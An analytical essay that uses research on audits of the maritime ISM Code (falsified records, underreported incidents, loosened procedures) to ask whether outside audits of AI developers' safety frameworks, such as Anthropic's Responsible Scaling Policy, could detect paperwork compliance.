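# Will AI developers' safety frameworks become paperwork? Evidence from audits of the ISM Code in shipping

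## The ISM Code, AI safety frameworks and the question

The International Safety Management Code (ISM Code) is an international code for operating ships safely and preventing pollution. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted it in 1993 and made it mandatory from 1998. The Code requires each shipping company to write its own safety management system (SMS), which consists of the policies, procedures, checklists and records it uses to run its ships. Outside auditors then check the company and each of its ships against the Code and the SMS.

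Similarly, leading developers of advanced AI models publish safety frameworks, their own policies for testing models for severe risks and applying safeguards. Governments have begun to ask for outside audits of these frameworks.

So in both fields the company writes much of what its auditors hold it to. This makes sense because the people who run a chemical tanker or train a large model know its particular hazards better than a regulator does. The danger is paperwork compliance, where the documents satisfy an auditor but the work departs from what they describe. Shipping has faced that danger for 28 years across tens of thousands of ships, and researchers, accident investigators and port inspectors have recorded much of what went wrong. The oldest AI safety framework dates from September 2023. How far did shipboard practice differ from the audited procedures, why did the auditors often miss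 the difference, and who noticed it? If the two cases are similar enough, the answers are relevant to anyone who now has to verify an AI developer's promises.

### How the Code arose

In March 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized just outside the harbour. According to IMO, 193 people died. Crew members had made mistakes, but the public inquiry found that managers ashore were also part of the cause. *What next as the International Safety Management Code turns 20?*, published by the surveyors' institute IIMS, quotes the inquiry's finding that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom.

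That finding shaped the response of IMO's assembly, which asked the same year for guidelines on how ferry companies manage safety, on board and ashore. IMO issued broader guidelines in 1989 and revised them in 1991. On 4 November 1993 the assembly adopted the Code through IMO's *Resolution A.741(18)* (1993). The Code became compulsory on 1 July 1998, when a new chapter of the Safety of Life at Sea Convention (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, came into force. IMO's *Safety management and safety culture* describes these steps.

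Most earlier maritime safety law was prescriptive, telling owners what equipment to fit and what to do. The Code instead sets goals and lets each company work out how to reach them. According to IMO's *Study on the effectiveness and effective implementation of the International Safety Management (ISM) Code* (2024), the reasoning was that no single rulebook could suit every kind of ship and trade, and that companies were best placed to identify the risks of their own operations.

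### One ship through the system

When the owner of a bulk carrier hands responsibility for running it to a management company, that manager becomes "the company" under the Code and must produce the SMS. The SMS must cover safety policy, the master's authority, crewing and training, shipboard operations, emergencies, the reporting of accidents and hazards, maintenance, document control, and the company's review of its own performance. The Code leaves most of the detail to the company.

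A typical procedure covers entry into enclosed spaces. The air in a cargo hold or ballast tank can be short of oxygen, and seafarers regularly die after climbing in. An SMS will therefore require that before anyone enters, an officer measures the air, someone stands by at the hatch, and the officer signs a permit recording both. The permit goes into a file. Similar forms exist for mooring, work at height, drills, maintenance and hours of rest.

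The company must also name a designated person ashore who has direct access to top management and monitors safety on the ships. The crew can take a problem to this person if the office has ignored it. The company must audit itself, ashore and on board, at least once a year.

The company then needs a Document of Compliance (DOC), which attests that its shore-side management meets the Code. The DOC lasts five years and is verified every year. The bulk carrier needs a Safety Management Certificate (SMC), which attests that the ship operates under the approved SMS. The SMC also lasts five years but has only one compulsory verification in that time, around the midpoint, so an outside auditor comes aboard to examine safety management about once every two and a half years. A company or ship that is new to the system can trade on interim certificates. According to Deutsche Flagge's *ISM Code / Amendment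 Status*, the standard forms for interim certificates date from amendments in force since July 2002.

An auditor who finds that the company has failed to meet a requirement records a non-conformity, or a major non-conformity if the failure seriously threatens safety. The requirement may come from the Code or from the company's own SMS. A company can therefore receive a non-conformity for breaking a rule it was not obliged to write, which gives it a reason to be careful about what it writes.

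The flag state, the country that registers the ship, is legally responsible for all this certification. Most flag states appoint recognized organizations (ROs) to audit the company and the ship and issue the certificates on their behalf. ROs are usually classification societies, private bodies that also survey hulls and machinery.

The other outside check is port state control (PSC). When the bulk carrier calls at a foreign port, that country's inspectors may board it, list its deficiencies and detain it if they are serious enough. The IMO study describes PSC as a last line of defence and a snapshot, less detailed and less intrusive than a flag state's own inspection ought to be. But PSC inspections are frequent, and the inspectors do not answer to the company or the flag state. Under the Tokyo Memorandum of Understanding, a pact among 22 port authorities in the Asia-Pacific region, inspectors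 carried out 30,887 inspections of 18,298 ships in 2023.

### One model through a safety framework

AI developers' frameworks differ in wording, but they usually include capability thresholds, evaluations of whether a model has reached them, matching safeguards, a procedure for deciding whether to deploy, and some internal governance to check that the other parts are followed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, has all of these. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and its policy is the longest-running of its kind.

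The policy sets out capability thresholds in four areas. One is the ability to give significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The others concern novel chemical or biological weapons, AI systems that could sabotage the organizations relying on them, and the automation of research. When the company has trained a new model, staff evaluate its capabilities and behaviour and write up the results. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. In the report, it must explain why the benefits justify the risks.

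For the basic weapons threshold, the company promises to maintain safeguards that include classifiers to block dangerous requests, access controls, bounties for people who find ways round the blocks, and security for the model. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what may be deployed. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the same risks anyway, the board and the trust must also approve it. Employees can report breaches anonymously.

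The clause on automated research illustrates what an auditor would have to work with. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It will also consider it met if the company observes *or expects* AI progress at double the earlier rate, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The earlier rate means both the pace the company would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brought a ninefold gain in effective scale, a doubled year would bring a roughly 81-fold gain.

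That is far more precise than most of what a ship's SMS contains, but it still left much to judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that had access to an unredacted copy, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. But METR also judged it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

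Then, on 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a share prospectus that it had determined the threshold to be met. Zinner reports that the company based this on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress, and that it had written the day before that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. An outsider can check whether Anthropic made a determination, but will find it harder to check the expectation behind it, especially when some of the underlying forecasts are confidential.

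Meeting the threshold does not oblige the company to stop, either. If it is met, the company plans to strengthen security, log and analyse all critical AI development inside the company, and have outsiders review its Risk Reports. The policy requires a delay only in certain competitive situations, for example when Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Otherwise Anthropic decides whether to pause. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models to let safety and security measures keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

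The resemblance to shipping is closest inside the company. The policy takes the place of the SMS, the company reviews its own compliance, and the Responsible Scaling Officer has some of the duties of a designated person ashore. The resemblance is weaker outside the company. Anthropic undertakes to commission a third party roughly once a year to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". This is separate from the kind of review METR did, which tests the reasoning in a Risk Report. Neither reviewer acts under the authority of a flag state, there is no certificate that can be withdrawn, and nobody like a port inspector visits uninvited. However, laws in California, New York and the European Union now draw on these frameworks, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes, with varying requirements for outside checks.

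### Three ways for a safety document to fail

People use "paperwork" as a complaint about several different things. It helps to separate three of them when judging an audit, because an auditor who is good at catching one may be unable to catch another. Entry into enclosed spaces is the example for all three.

Sometimes documents multiply without changing the work. After a near miss, for example, a company adds a second checklist to the entry permit, and after an audit it adds a third. The crew fill in all three truthfully and climb into the tank exactly as they did before. No rule is broken, so an auditor who compares the forms with the SMS will find everything in order. But the extra forms take time and attention, and they lower seafarers' opinion of forms. In AI, the corresponding worry is that reports will grow without altering any decision. The chapter on misalignment in Anthropic's August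 report runs from page 17 to past page 80 and sets out its argument in eight numbered claims. Readers can't judge the chapter by its length. They would need to know whether anybody trained, tested or released a model differently because of it.

Records can also be false, as when an officer signs for an air measurement without taking it. The procedure may be good, and the file looks the same as it would on a well-run ship, so the auditor needs evidence that did not come from the person who filled in the form. The best-known example in shipping is the falsification of hours-of-rest records, which the IMO study, reviewing earlier research, called widespread. At an AI developer, a false record might be a log showing that staff had reviewed every flagged conversation when they had reviewed a tenth of them, or a test report for a model slightly different from the one the company released.

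The company can also loosen the text of the SMS until it is easy to meet. Suppose the SMS requires crews to measure the air in a tank every two hours, and they keep missing measurements. The company could supply more meters or more people, or it could change the rule to "at suitable intervals". Changing the rule would remove the non-conformity without improving the air in the tank, and an auditor who checks the crew against the current text would report an improvement.

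AI developers revise their frameworks often and for many reasons, so examples need care. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four shortfalls, which it judged to have posed minimal risk. One was a round of evaluations that it finished three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months. Its reason, which Anthropic (2026) still gives on its policy page, was that the short interval led to rushed and lower-quality tests. That may well be right, in which case the rule needed changing, and a three-day delay matters little. Even so, Anthropic responded to a gap between its practice and its policy by changing the policy.

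The larger revision came in February 2026. The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The current version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. The revision also added duties, including the Risk Reports, but it weakened the central promise, and a reviewer checking compliance with the current text would have no reason to mention that.

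Changes to an AI safety framework can be easier for outsiders to trace than changes to an SMS. An SMS is an internal document, and outsiders seldom see what last year's edition required. Anthropic publishes old versions of its framework with a log of changes, so anyone can compare them.

Fixing one of these failures can also worsen another, which is a practical reason to treat them separately. A company that worries about false entries will ask for countersignatures and photographs, which add to its paperwork. If it tries to reduce the paperwork, it may well remove the one specific number that an auditor could have checked.

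### The 2024 study of the Code

Much of the recent evidence on shipping comes from a study that the IMO Secretariat commissioned and published in September 2024. Four people wrote it: Michelle Grech, a human-factors specialist at the Australian Maritime Safety Authority; Margareta Lützhöft, a professor and master mariner; Birgit Pauksztat, a sociologist who studies seafarers; and Jörgen Zachau, an accident investigator with more than twenty years at sea. Their conclusions are not IMO's, though IMO's safety committee took up several of the recommendations in June 2025, according to World Maritime University's *Special Lecture on Revising the International Safety Management (ISM) Code*.

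The panel planned to collect several kinds of evidence, each weak in its own way, and see where they agreed. It interviewed 30 of the 51 stakeholders it invited, mostly for about 75 minutes and in confidence. Ten were shipping companies, seven were flag states, four were PSC regimes and one was an RO; the rest represented companies, seafarers, consultants and the firms that vet ships. One RO is few, given that ROs do most of the auditing, but four more answered the same questions in writing.

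An online survey drew 1,501 working seafarers. The panel analysed the answers that 273 of them gave to an open question about which parts of the Code needed improvement. A third of these respondents were masters and almost all the others were officers. Very few were ratings, who do much of the manual work that the procedures describe. The comments about paperwork therefore mainly reflect the views of officers who chose to answer the question.

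Six recognized organizations and one flag state supplied findings from their Document of Compliance and Safety Management Certificate audits between 2019 and 2023. The panel took port inspection data for 2013 to 2023 from the Tokyo database, which classifies ISM deficiencies in unusual detail. Port authorities choose many of the ships they inspect by risk, so the inspected ships are not a random sample of those that call at their ports.

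The accident evidence needs the most caution. The panel used 65 investigation reports on accidents since 2010, nearly all of them from a search of IMO's casualty database for entries containing the phrase "International Safety Management" or "Safety Management System". Two analysts with seafaring backgrounds then judged whether each report identified the SMS as a contributing factor, and whether an inspection before the accident could have revealed the problem. They answered yes to the first question in 53 cases. World Maritime University reported that SMS shortcomings contributed to over 80 percent of the accidents reviewed, which is accurate but easy to misread. Reports that mention safety management are the most likely to identify it as a factor, so the figure is no guide to accidents in general. The second question called for the analysts' opinion, which they formed already knowing what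 had gone wrong, and the IMO study acknowledges that other analysts might have answered it somewhat differently.

The panel also could not check what port inspectors later found on ships that had passed their audits, and this limit matters more for the question of what auditors miss. The ROs and the flag state recorded their findings in different formats and at different levels of detail, and most of the data omitted ships' identification numbers for confidentiality. The panel could therefore only count auditors' findings and port inspectors' findings separately.

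## Did the Code make shipping safer?

A safety management system can be full of pointless forms and still save lives. The crew might follow only the parts that matter, or a careless owner might buy better equipment because an audit is coming. If the Code sharply reduced accidents, a regulator could reasonably tolerate a lot of paperwork, in shipping or in AI. Accident figures can show whether ships became safer, but most of the evidence is weak on what would have happened without the Code.

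### Ship losses

The world's fleet lost about 200 large ships a year three decades ago and 26 in 2023, according to Allianz Commercial's *Shipping losses hit all-time low despite increasing risks for the whole sector* (2024). Later counts differ a little. IIMS's *Allianz Safety and Shipping Review 2025* gives 35 for 2023 and 27 for 2024, and Trans.info's *Shipping losses fall to historic lows* (2026) gives 43 for 2025. The fall in losses is very large on any of these figures, especially as the fleet was growing. *A validation study of ISM Code's continual effectiveness* (Mok, D'agostini and Ryoo, 2023) puts the growth of the world's merchant fleet at 63 percent over two decades.

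The timing of the fall in ship losses isn't clear evidence that the Code caused it. The Code became compulsory for passenger ships, tankers and bulk carriers in July 1998 and for most other cargo ships in July 2002. Losses had roughly halved by 2015, when the fleet lost 105 ships, and then fell by about three quarters between 2015 and 2024. So the steepest proportional fall came more than a decade after the 2002 deadline. A change in safety culture might take that long to reduce losses, but so might the replacement of old ships with new ones.

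Other changes in those years could also have made shipping safer. Mok and colleagues cite a review by Lloyd's List Intelligence, a shipping data firm, which credits digital systems, modern construction rules and tighter supervision as well as a better safety culture. Governments also revised the training convention for seafarers and introduced a satellite-based distress system, and port inspections spread. According to the 2024 IMO study, oil companies set their own standards for the tankers they charter, partly because they lacked confidence in certification under the Code. Some of the improvement in tanker safety may therefore be due to those standards rather than to the Code.

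Total losses are also a narrow measure, because they exclude accidents that kill crew but leave the ship intact, such as a seafarer suffocating in a ballast tank. The IMO study cites a broader count of serious casualties, including breakdowns, groundings and fires, which rose from 2,773 in 2014 to 2,951 in 2023. That 6 percent rise is weak evidence against the Code, because the fleet grew and the count is erratic, with reported incidents falling by 16 percent in 2025 alone. More worryingly, the same study reports that InterManager, the ship managers' association, saw no noticeable decrease between 2013 and 2023 in crew deaths and accidents involving falls, enclosed spaces and lifeboats, which are hazards that permits and checklists ought to control.

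### Comparing ships before and after

The Code's two starting dates created something close to an experiment. In *Evaluating the ISM Code Using Port State Control Statistics*, Mejia (2005) treated the ships that had to comply in 1998 as a test group, and the later and exempt ships as a control group. He compared how the two groups' deficiencies changed between 1996–97 and 1999–2000, using 2,845 inspections of 908 foreign ships in Swedish ports. He counted every deficiency, including those that inspectors had not labelled as ISM failures, because he reasoned that a working SMS would have ensured that a life raft was serviced on time, however the inspector classified the deficiency.

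| Ships | Deficiencies per inspection, 1996–97 | Deficiencies per inspection, 1999–2000 | Detained, 1996–97 | Detained, 1999–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under the Code from 1998 | 1.81 | 1.62 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Under the Code later, or exempt | 1.55 | 1.61 | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Detentions halved among the ships that the Code covered (top row), but they fell by almost the same amount, about 1.7 percentage points, among the ships that it did not yet cover. The top row alone therefore does not show that the Code caused the fall. The deficiency figures favour the Code, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

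Mejia's sample was too small to show whether the Code had a useful effect or none. A simple before-and-after comparison would need roughly 6,700 inspections in each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-quarter fall in the detention rate, from 3.2 to 2.4 percent. For the ships under the Code, Mejia had 694 inspections in one period and 548 in the other.

Mejia also had summary figures for about 93,000 inspections in the Tokyo region, where deficiencies per inspection fell from 3.02 to 2.67 in the test group and rose from 2.94 to 3.26 in the control group. An effective Code would produce that pattern, though these changes weren't statistically significant either. Mejia concluded that the Code had the potential to make shipboard work safer, but that inspection statistics could not prove its success or failure. One reason is that inspectors differ. Under the same Code, the detention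 rate between 1995 and 2003 fell from 7 to 2 percent in US ports and rose from 6 to 8 percent in the Tokyo region.

The most favourable numbers come from insurance. Mejia reports that the Swedish Club, a marine insurer, compared hull claims for ships in the Code's first phase with those for ships in the second. The ratio, set at 100 for 1995–96, fell to 85 by 1997–98 and to 67 the next year, then rose to 78 by 2000–01. The sharp drop came when the Code took effect for the first group. The partial recovery might mean that the effect wore off, or that the second group was also improving as it prepared for its 2002 deadline.

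*Analysis of accidents in Greek shipping during the pre- and post-ISM period* (Tzannatos and Kokotos, 2009) had no control group, but it examined accidents directly. It covered 268 accidents to Greek-flagged ships between 1993 and 2006, all of which the Hellenic Coast Guard had formally investigated. Investigators held a person ultimately responsible in 63.9 percent of the accidents before the Code and 51.7 percent of those after it. The difference was only just significant at the usual 5 percent level (p = 0.045), and Tzannatos and Kokotos concluded that the Code was effective.

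The share of accidents blamed on people could fall without any drop in human error, for example if engines failed more often. The percentages work out to 76 of 119 accidents before the Code and 77 of 149 after it. If the periods divide in mid-1998, the second is about three years longer, so accidents blamed on people fell from about 14 a year to 9, while other accidents stayed at about 8 a year. These rates favour the Code more than the totals do, but Tzannatos and Kokotos do not adjust for the number of Greek ships at sea in each period.

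The breakdown by ship type is harder to explain as an effect of the Code. Nearly all the change came from tankers and passenger ferries that carry vehicles, where the human share fell from 84 to 55 percent. On other ships it went from 49.3 to 48.7 percent. Bulk carriers, which had more than half of the accidents among those other ships, came under the Code on the same day as tankers. Something particular to tankers and ferries, such as oil-company vetting or closer attention after ferry disasters, would explain the figures at least as well.

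Mok and colleagues also cite a follow-up by Tzannatos, *Human Element and Accidents in Greek Shipping* (2010), for a 12.2 percent reduction in human-caused accidents. This is the same drop in the human-caused share of the same 268 accidents, from 63.9 to 51.7 percent, so it adds no independent confirmation and doesn't measure how many accidents were avoided.

In their own study, Mok and colleagues looked for a lasting effect in 32 years of Korean data. The adjusted number of merchant-ship accidents averaged about 143 a year in 1989–1996 and 127 in 2013–2020, and the differences among the four eight-year periods were not significant. Merchant ships fared better than Korean fishing boats, which are outside the Code, but the two differ in so many ways that fishing boats make a poor control group. Serious accidents to merchant ships did decline worldwide under the same Code. Reporting may explain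 part of the Korean result, because minor accidents rose from 665 in 2005–2012 to 1,051 in the next eight years while more serious ones decreased. It is impossible to tell from the totals whether ships had more accidents or owners reported more of them.

### The IMO expert group

IMO first tried to answer this question in its *Assessment of the impact and effectiveness of implementation of the ISM Code* (2005), the work of an expert group from governments, industry and universities. The group looked for hard data but largely gave up. Port inspection regimes sent nothing when asked, the classification societies warned that their records were not comparable over time, and the insurers' claims data did not help. Above all, the group saw no way to separate the Code's effect from the effects of other rules introduced in the same years.

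It relied on questionnaires instead. Replies came from 2,959 seafarers (the group discarded 257 as spoiled or duplicates), 89 shore staff, 39 companies and 32 of the 162 flag states it had approached. The replies were overwhelmingly favourable, and 95 percent of the seafarers said that ships had become safer places to work. But the answers didn't match the members' own experience, and the group concluded that people who had benefited from the Code were the most interested in replying. It described the results as the experience of the Code's supporters and said that only field researchers could capture the views of everyone else.

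Eighteen flag states reported fewer casualties since 1998, eleven reported no change and one reported more. But the survey did not investigate causes, so these answers add little evidence beyond the loss figures.

Before the Code, 36 percent of the companies already had an SMS and another 41 percent had something similar. These companies were volunteers and probably ahead of the rest of the industry, so the true proportions may have been lower. Still, many companies were already trying to manage safety, and the Code added a certificate and more documents. Any comparison of safety before and after 1998 could therefore find little change even if safety management works very well.

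### Norwegian passenger ships

A single accident total can also hide opposite trends. *One size fits all?* (Størkersen, Antonsen and Kongsvik, 2016) reports that on passenger ships in Norwegian waters, personal injuries had fallen considerably since 2000, while ship accidents, chiefly groundings, fires and collisions with quays and bridges, had risen. The authorities recorded 2,704 injuries and 938 ship accidents between 2000 and 2014. The trends also diverged when measured per 1,000 vessels.

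To find out why, they interviewed 47 people: 19 officials, plus 12 office staff and 16 crew members from companies running high-speed passenger craft. Their explanation depends on the kind of work. People usually hurt themselves while mooring, loading, cooking or doing maintenance. Simple procedures, such as wearing protective equipment or analysing the risks beforehand, suit these jobs. Crews tended to accept such rules, which fitted their idea of good seamanship, and generally had time to follow them.

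Navigators, however, had procedures that conflicted with their other duties. They were required to concentrate entirely on navigation, with no irrelevant visitors or conversation on the bridge, but they also had to take customers' calls, answer emails from the office, find replacements for sick colleagues and fill in logs, often while under way. One navigator went through the manual during his interview and pointed out rules that he agreed with but could not keep. More crew would have helped, but a new procedure costs a company much less than another crew member, and Norwegian counties choose the cheapest bidder if other things are equal. Most counties also fine operators for missing the timetable. On this account, the Code helped to prevent injuries, but the paperwork that came with it contributed to groundings.

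Commercial pressure alone might explain the groundings, since tight timetables and small crews would distract navigators even if the Code required no paperwork. Størkersen and colleagues blame both commercial pressure and paperwork, but their interviews are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

Changes in reporting could explain both the injury trend and the ship accident trend. A crew can keep quiet about a sprained wrist more easily than about a ferry that has hit a quay, so injuries may have dropped out of the statistics while ship accidents stayed in. Størkersen and colleagues mention reporting, along with automation and reduced crews, but argue that the trends differ too much for these factors to explain all of the variation. They don't estimate how much each factor could explain. The link to the two kinds of accident is also their own inference, because they didn't ask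 their interviewees about it. Norway applied the Code to passenger ships in 1995, so the statistics, which begin in 2000, don't cover these ships before the Code.

The explanation is still plausible. If it is right, a safety system can reduce frequent, simple accidents without protecting against rarer, more complicated ones, and a falling injury rate would be poor evidence of protection against disasters. AI safety frameworks deal mainly with rare, severe accidents.

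### What a convincing test would have needed

The 2024 IMO study describes most research on the Code's specific benefits as inconclusive and some of the rest as mixed. Besides having confounders, these studies sort ships by whether the Code applied, so a ship whose crew never opened the manual counts the same as one whose crew used it every day. If such a study finds no effect, the reason may be that safety management does not work or that too few companies practised it. Only the second would be paperwork compliance, and accident totals cannot distinguish the two.

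For a convincing test, ships of the same type would have had to adopt the Code on different, randomly chosen dates. Researchers would have needed accident counts per day at sea, based on fixed definitions and sources the companies did not control, and observers on board to record whether crews followed the procedures. They would also have had to choose their measures before seeing the data. Mejia found a significant drop in inspections with 14 or more deficiencies among ships under the Code, but he chose that threshold after looking at the data and warned readers not to take the result at face value.

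Part of such a test was possible in the four years between the two phases. But when Mejia asked the secretariat of the European port inspection regime and several national administrations for detailed records, only Sweden could supply them digitally. Most of the others had computerized only their annual summaries and kept the inspection reports on paper in storage. Since July 2002 the Code has covered nearly all large merchant ships in international trade, so researchers no longer have a comparable group of ships outside it.

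## What seafarers and managers say about written procedures

An officer who signs a permit to enter an enclosed space knows whether anyone measured the air first. Researchers have asked seafarers and their managers about such forms since the Code's early years, and the answers conflict, sometimes within a single questionnaire. How well any of these answers serves as evidence of paperwork compliance depends partly on who gave it and what they might have risked by answering honestly.

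### Anderson's 2001 survey

Anderson (2013), in *Managing Safety at Sea*, describes the first major survey of how companies and crews were applying the Code. From April 2001 he sent out more than 70,000 questionnaires, many with a trade union newspaper and a seafarers' mission newspaper. By the end of November nearly 3,000 had come back, or about 4 percent. With so few replies, people with strong views could easily dominate the results, and Anderson acknowledges that those who fill in questionnaires may not be typical.

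Seafarers of at least 54 nationalities sent nearly 2,000 of the replies. Two thirds of them were masters or senior officers, but about 250 were ratings, whose views are almost absent from the comments analysed in the 2024 IMO study. The other replies came from shipping companies and from outsiders such as pilots, surveyors and insurers.

Most seafarers and companies gave encouraging answers to the general questions:

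| Statement | Seafarers who agreed | Companies that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| The company has a no-blame culture | 57% | 61% |
| People work within a safety culture | 62% | 59% |
| People feel that the SMS is their own | 54% | 67% |

The great majority of seafarers also said their ships reported most or all accidents, but more than 250 said their ships reported only serious ones, and 87 said their ships reported none.

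Later on the form, Anderson asked why people might be reluctant to report. Respondents could tick a box for no reluctance or choose up to three reasons from a list. Nearly half of the seafarers indicated they were reluctant to report even accidents, and the results for near misses and non-conformities were almost identical. Many ticked the box for no reluctance but also gave reasons for being reluctant.

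The two sets of answers can both be true, since a master can dislike reporting an accident and still do it. Giving people a list of possible reasons also encourages them to pick some, and Anderson accepts that critics could call these questions leading. But the number of reports gave him another reason to doubt the encouraging answers. About 80 percent of respondents said each ship reported between one and ten accidents a year, and they gave the same range for near misses. Anderson reproduces a common rule of thumb that there are 600 incidents without harm for every 41 that cause injury or damage, or about 15 to one. By that ratio, even a ship with one accident a year should report about 15 near misses. The ratio is crude, but it would have to be badly wrong for these reports to be complete.

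Anderson concludes that a ship that reports nothing deserves suspicion, while one that reports many near misses and few accidents may have a system that is starting to work. Similarly, an AI developer that discloses four shortfalls, as Anthropic did in 2024, may be following its framework more closely than one that discloses none.

He also asked the companies to guess what their crews would say. Only 37 percent thought their seafarers would say the company had a no-blame culture, but 57 percent of seafarers did. Managers apparently expected more fear of blame than crews admitted to. Some of the crews' forms went back through the company's office, which may have made the answers more polite.

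### Two tanker companies

Between 2006 and 2009, Bhattacharya studied two tanker companies with offices in Europe for *The effectiveness of the ISM Code* (2012). He interviewed 20 managers for about an hour each and 67 seafarers for about 90 minutes each, read the companies' manuals and their correspondence with the ships, and kept a diary during 49 days on four of the ships. He could therefore compare what people told him with what he saw them do, while Anderson had to rely on what people wrote on a form.

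Both companies had valid certificates, good reputations and detention rates well below the industry average, and both carried cargo for oil companies such as BP and Shell. Any gap between their documents and their practice therefore could not be blamed on a few rogue operators. But two companies cannot show how common such gaps are. A doctoral thesis from the same fieldwork, *The Impact of the ISM Code on the Management of Occupational Health* (Bhattacharya, 2009), examines risk assessment, incident reporting, and audit and review. The thesis and the article count as one study, though later reviews cite them separately.

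Managers thought they had already done most of the risk assessment. In their view, the safety management system was based on regulations and standard maritime guidelines and covered every kind of shipboard operation, so crews needed only to follow it. They blamed accidents on people who had not followed it. Managers had some reason to want a uniform system. "How can I know what goes on our ships?" one senior manager asked. The ships were out of their sight for most of the year, and the whole crew changed every few months.

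All the seafarers in both companies dismissed the safety management system. Officers said that the checklists were reminders at best, that they filled them in mostly out of habit, and that they judged risks from experience. A chief officer said the manual listed the checks to make before cleaning tanks, which everyone already knew, but didn't help when things went wrong, as they did every day.

Some of this may be professional pride, but engineers on one of the ships did follow a manual other than the company's. It contained instructions for maintaining that ship's machinery, diagrams of the piping, and notes on hazards that people had met while doing each job. The engineers updated it themselves, and it was older than the current managers' contract to run the ship. They were willing to follow written procedures, but wanted ones that described their own ship and that they could correct.

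Managers judged compliance largely from paperwork. Superintendents visited each ship every three to six months, and an ISM auditor came once a year. Otherwise the office relied on logbooks, forms and checklists. One manager told Bhattacharya that good paperwork reflected a well-run ship. On all four voyages, the officers spent several hours a week on this paperwork, often in the evenings or while on watch. They filled in some forms long after the event and falsified others.

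One diary entry describes a second officer who spent part of his watch filling in the planning forms for the previous passage, which the ship had already finished. The forms would have looked like any other passage plan in the file, but they were too late to serve their purpose, which is to identify the dangers of a route before the ship sails it. Filling them in also took his attention away from the sea.

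Bhattacharya explains this behaviour mainly by how companies employ seafarers. Most crew members worked on short contracts and worried about getting the next one. The people who could influence that decision seldom saw them work, but did see their forms. It was therefore safest for an officer to leave a complete file, whether or not the entries were true. Disagreeing openly with the SMS was risky, so crews filled in the forms without objecting and ran the ship in other ways.

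Ratings protected themselves by keeping quiet. Superintendents noticed their silence in safety meetings and wondered whether the cause was poor English, poor training or a lack of motivation. The ratings told Bhattacharya that they feared seeming loud or disobedient. One of them, who had two children at university, explained that "talking too much is not good" and that a bad remark in his appraisal report could lose him his next contract.

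Bhattacharya calls the implementation of the Code in these companies a failure. His evidence supports that judgement if the aim was to involve crews in managing risk, and it also shows that some records were unreliable. It doesn't show that the ships were dangerous. Their safety records were at least as good as the average for their companies, and the crews took care of one another using what they had learned at sea. A ship can evidently keep false records and still have a respectable safety record, at least for some years, so an outsider can learn little from the safety record about whether the forms are true.

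### Why incidents go unreported

The written policy in both tanker companies promised that nobody would be blamed for reporting an incident, but the reporting forms included questions such as whether someone had ignored regulations to finish the job. The suggested root causes included lack of ability, lack of knowledge and failure to follow rules. Some managers denied that the system blamed individuals, but many admitted to Bhattacharya that they could not avoid it. A designated person said that the company looked for the root cause and also identified who was at fault, because ignoring a faulty crew member would be too idealistic.

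Managers reasonably worried that the company had to do something about an officer who kept making the same dangerous mistake. But this made crews reluctant to report minor incidents. One chief officer said they reported an incident only if it damaged the ship or perhaps the jetty, or if someone was hurt, because reporting anything less would give the office something to use against them. Fear of blame was the most common finding on all four ships, whatever the seafarer's rank or nationality.

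Anderson found much the same worry about jobs and careers in his survey. Few seafarers gave fear of prosecution as a reason for not reporting, though he had expected it, and hardly any mentioned losing a bonus for accident-free work. Besides their careers, they mentioned lack of time, personal pride and the feeling that reporting was a waste of time. A no-blame policy will not persuade people to write reports they expect the office to ignore, and these seafarers had some reason to expect that. Only 54 percent said the office always replied to an accident report with corrective action, and only 36 percent said someone always checked afterwards whether the correction had worked.

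One chief mate sent Anderson an account of being punished after an honest discussion of a near miss. An instrument for testing air had failed, and crew members had climbed ten feet down into a cargo tank that was unfit to enter. They noticed the smell and got out unharmed. The crew discussed the incident at a safety meeting, as they should have, and someone then reported it anonymously to the United States Coast Guard, which sent the chief mate a warning letter for not following the SMS. He said that his employer gave him no support, demoted him to second mate and never restored his rank. Anonymity protected the person who reported the incident, but the chief mate had no such protection when he discussed it openly. His employer may have had another version of events, but his shipmates would have seen what happened to him and were probably less willing to speak at the next safety meeting.

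A Filipino rating described another way reports become unreliable. He wrote that most officers on his ships reported an incident if a rating was to blame but covered it up if they were at fault themselves. If he was right, a company that analysed the reports would conclude that its ratings caused most incidents, and might respond by giving ratings more training and having officers supervise them more closely.

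A crew that fears blame will produce many complete checklists and few incident reports, because a signed checklist protects the officer and a near-miss report exposes him to blame. A manager who sees only the files could easily take both as signs of a safe ship.

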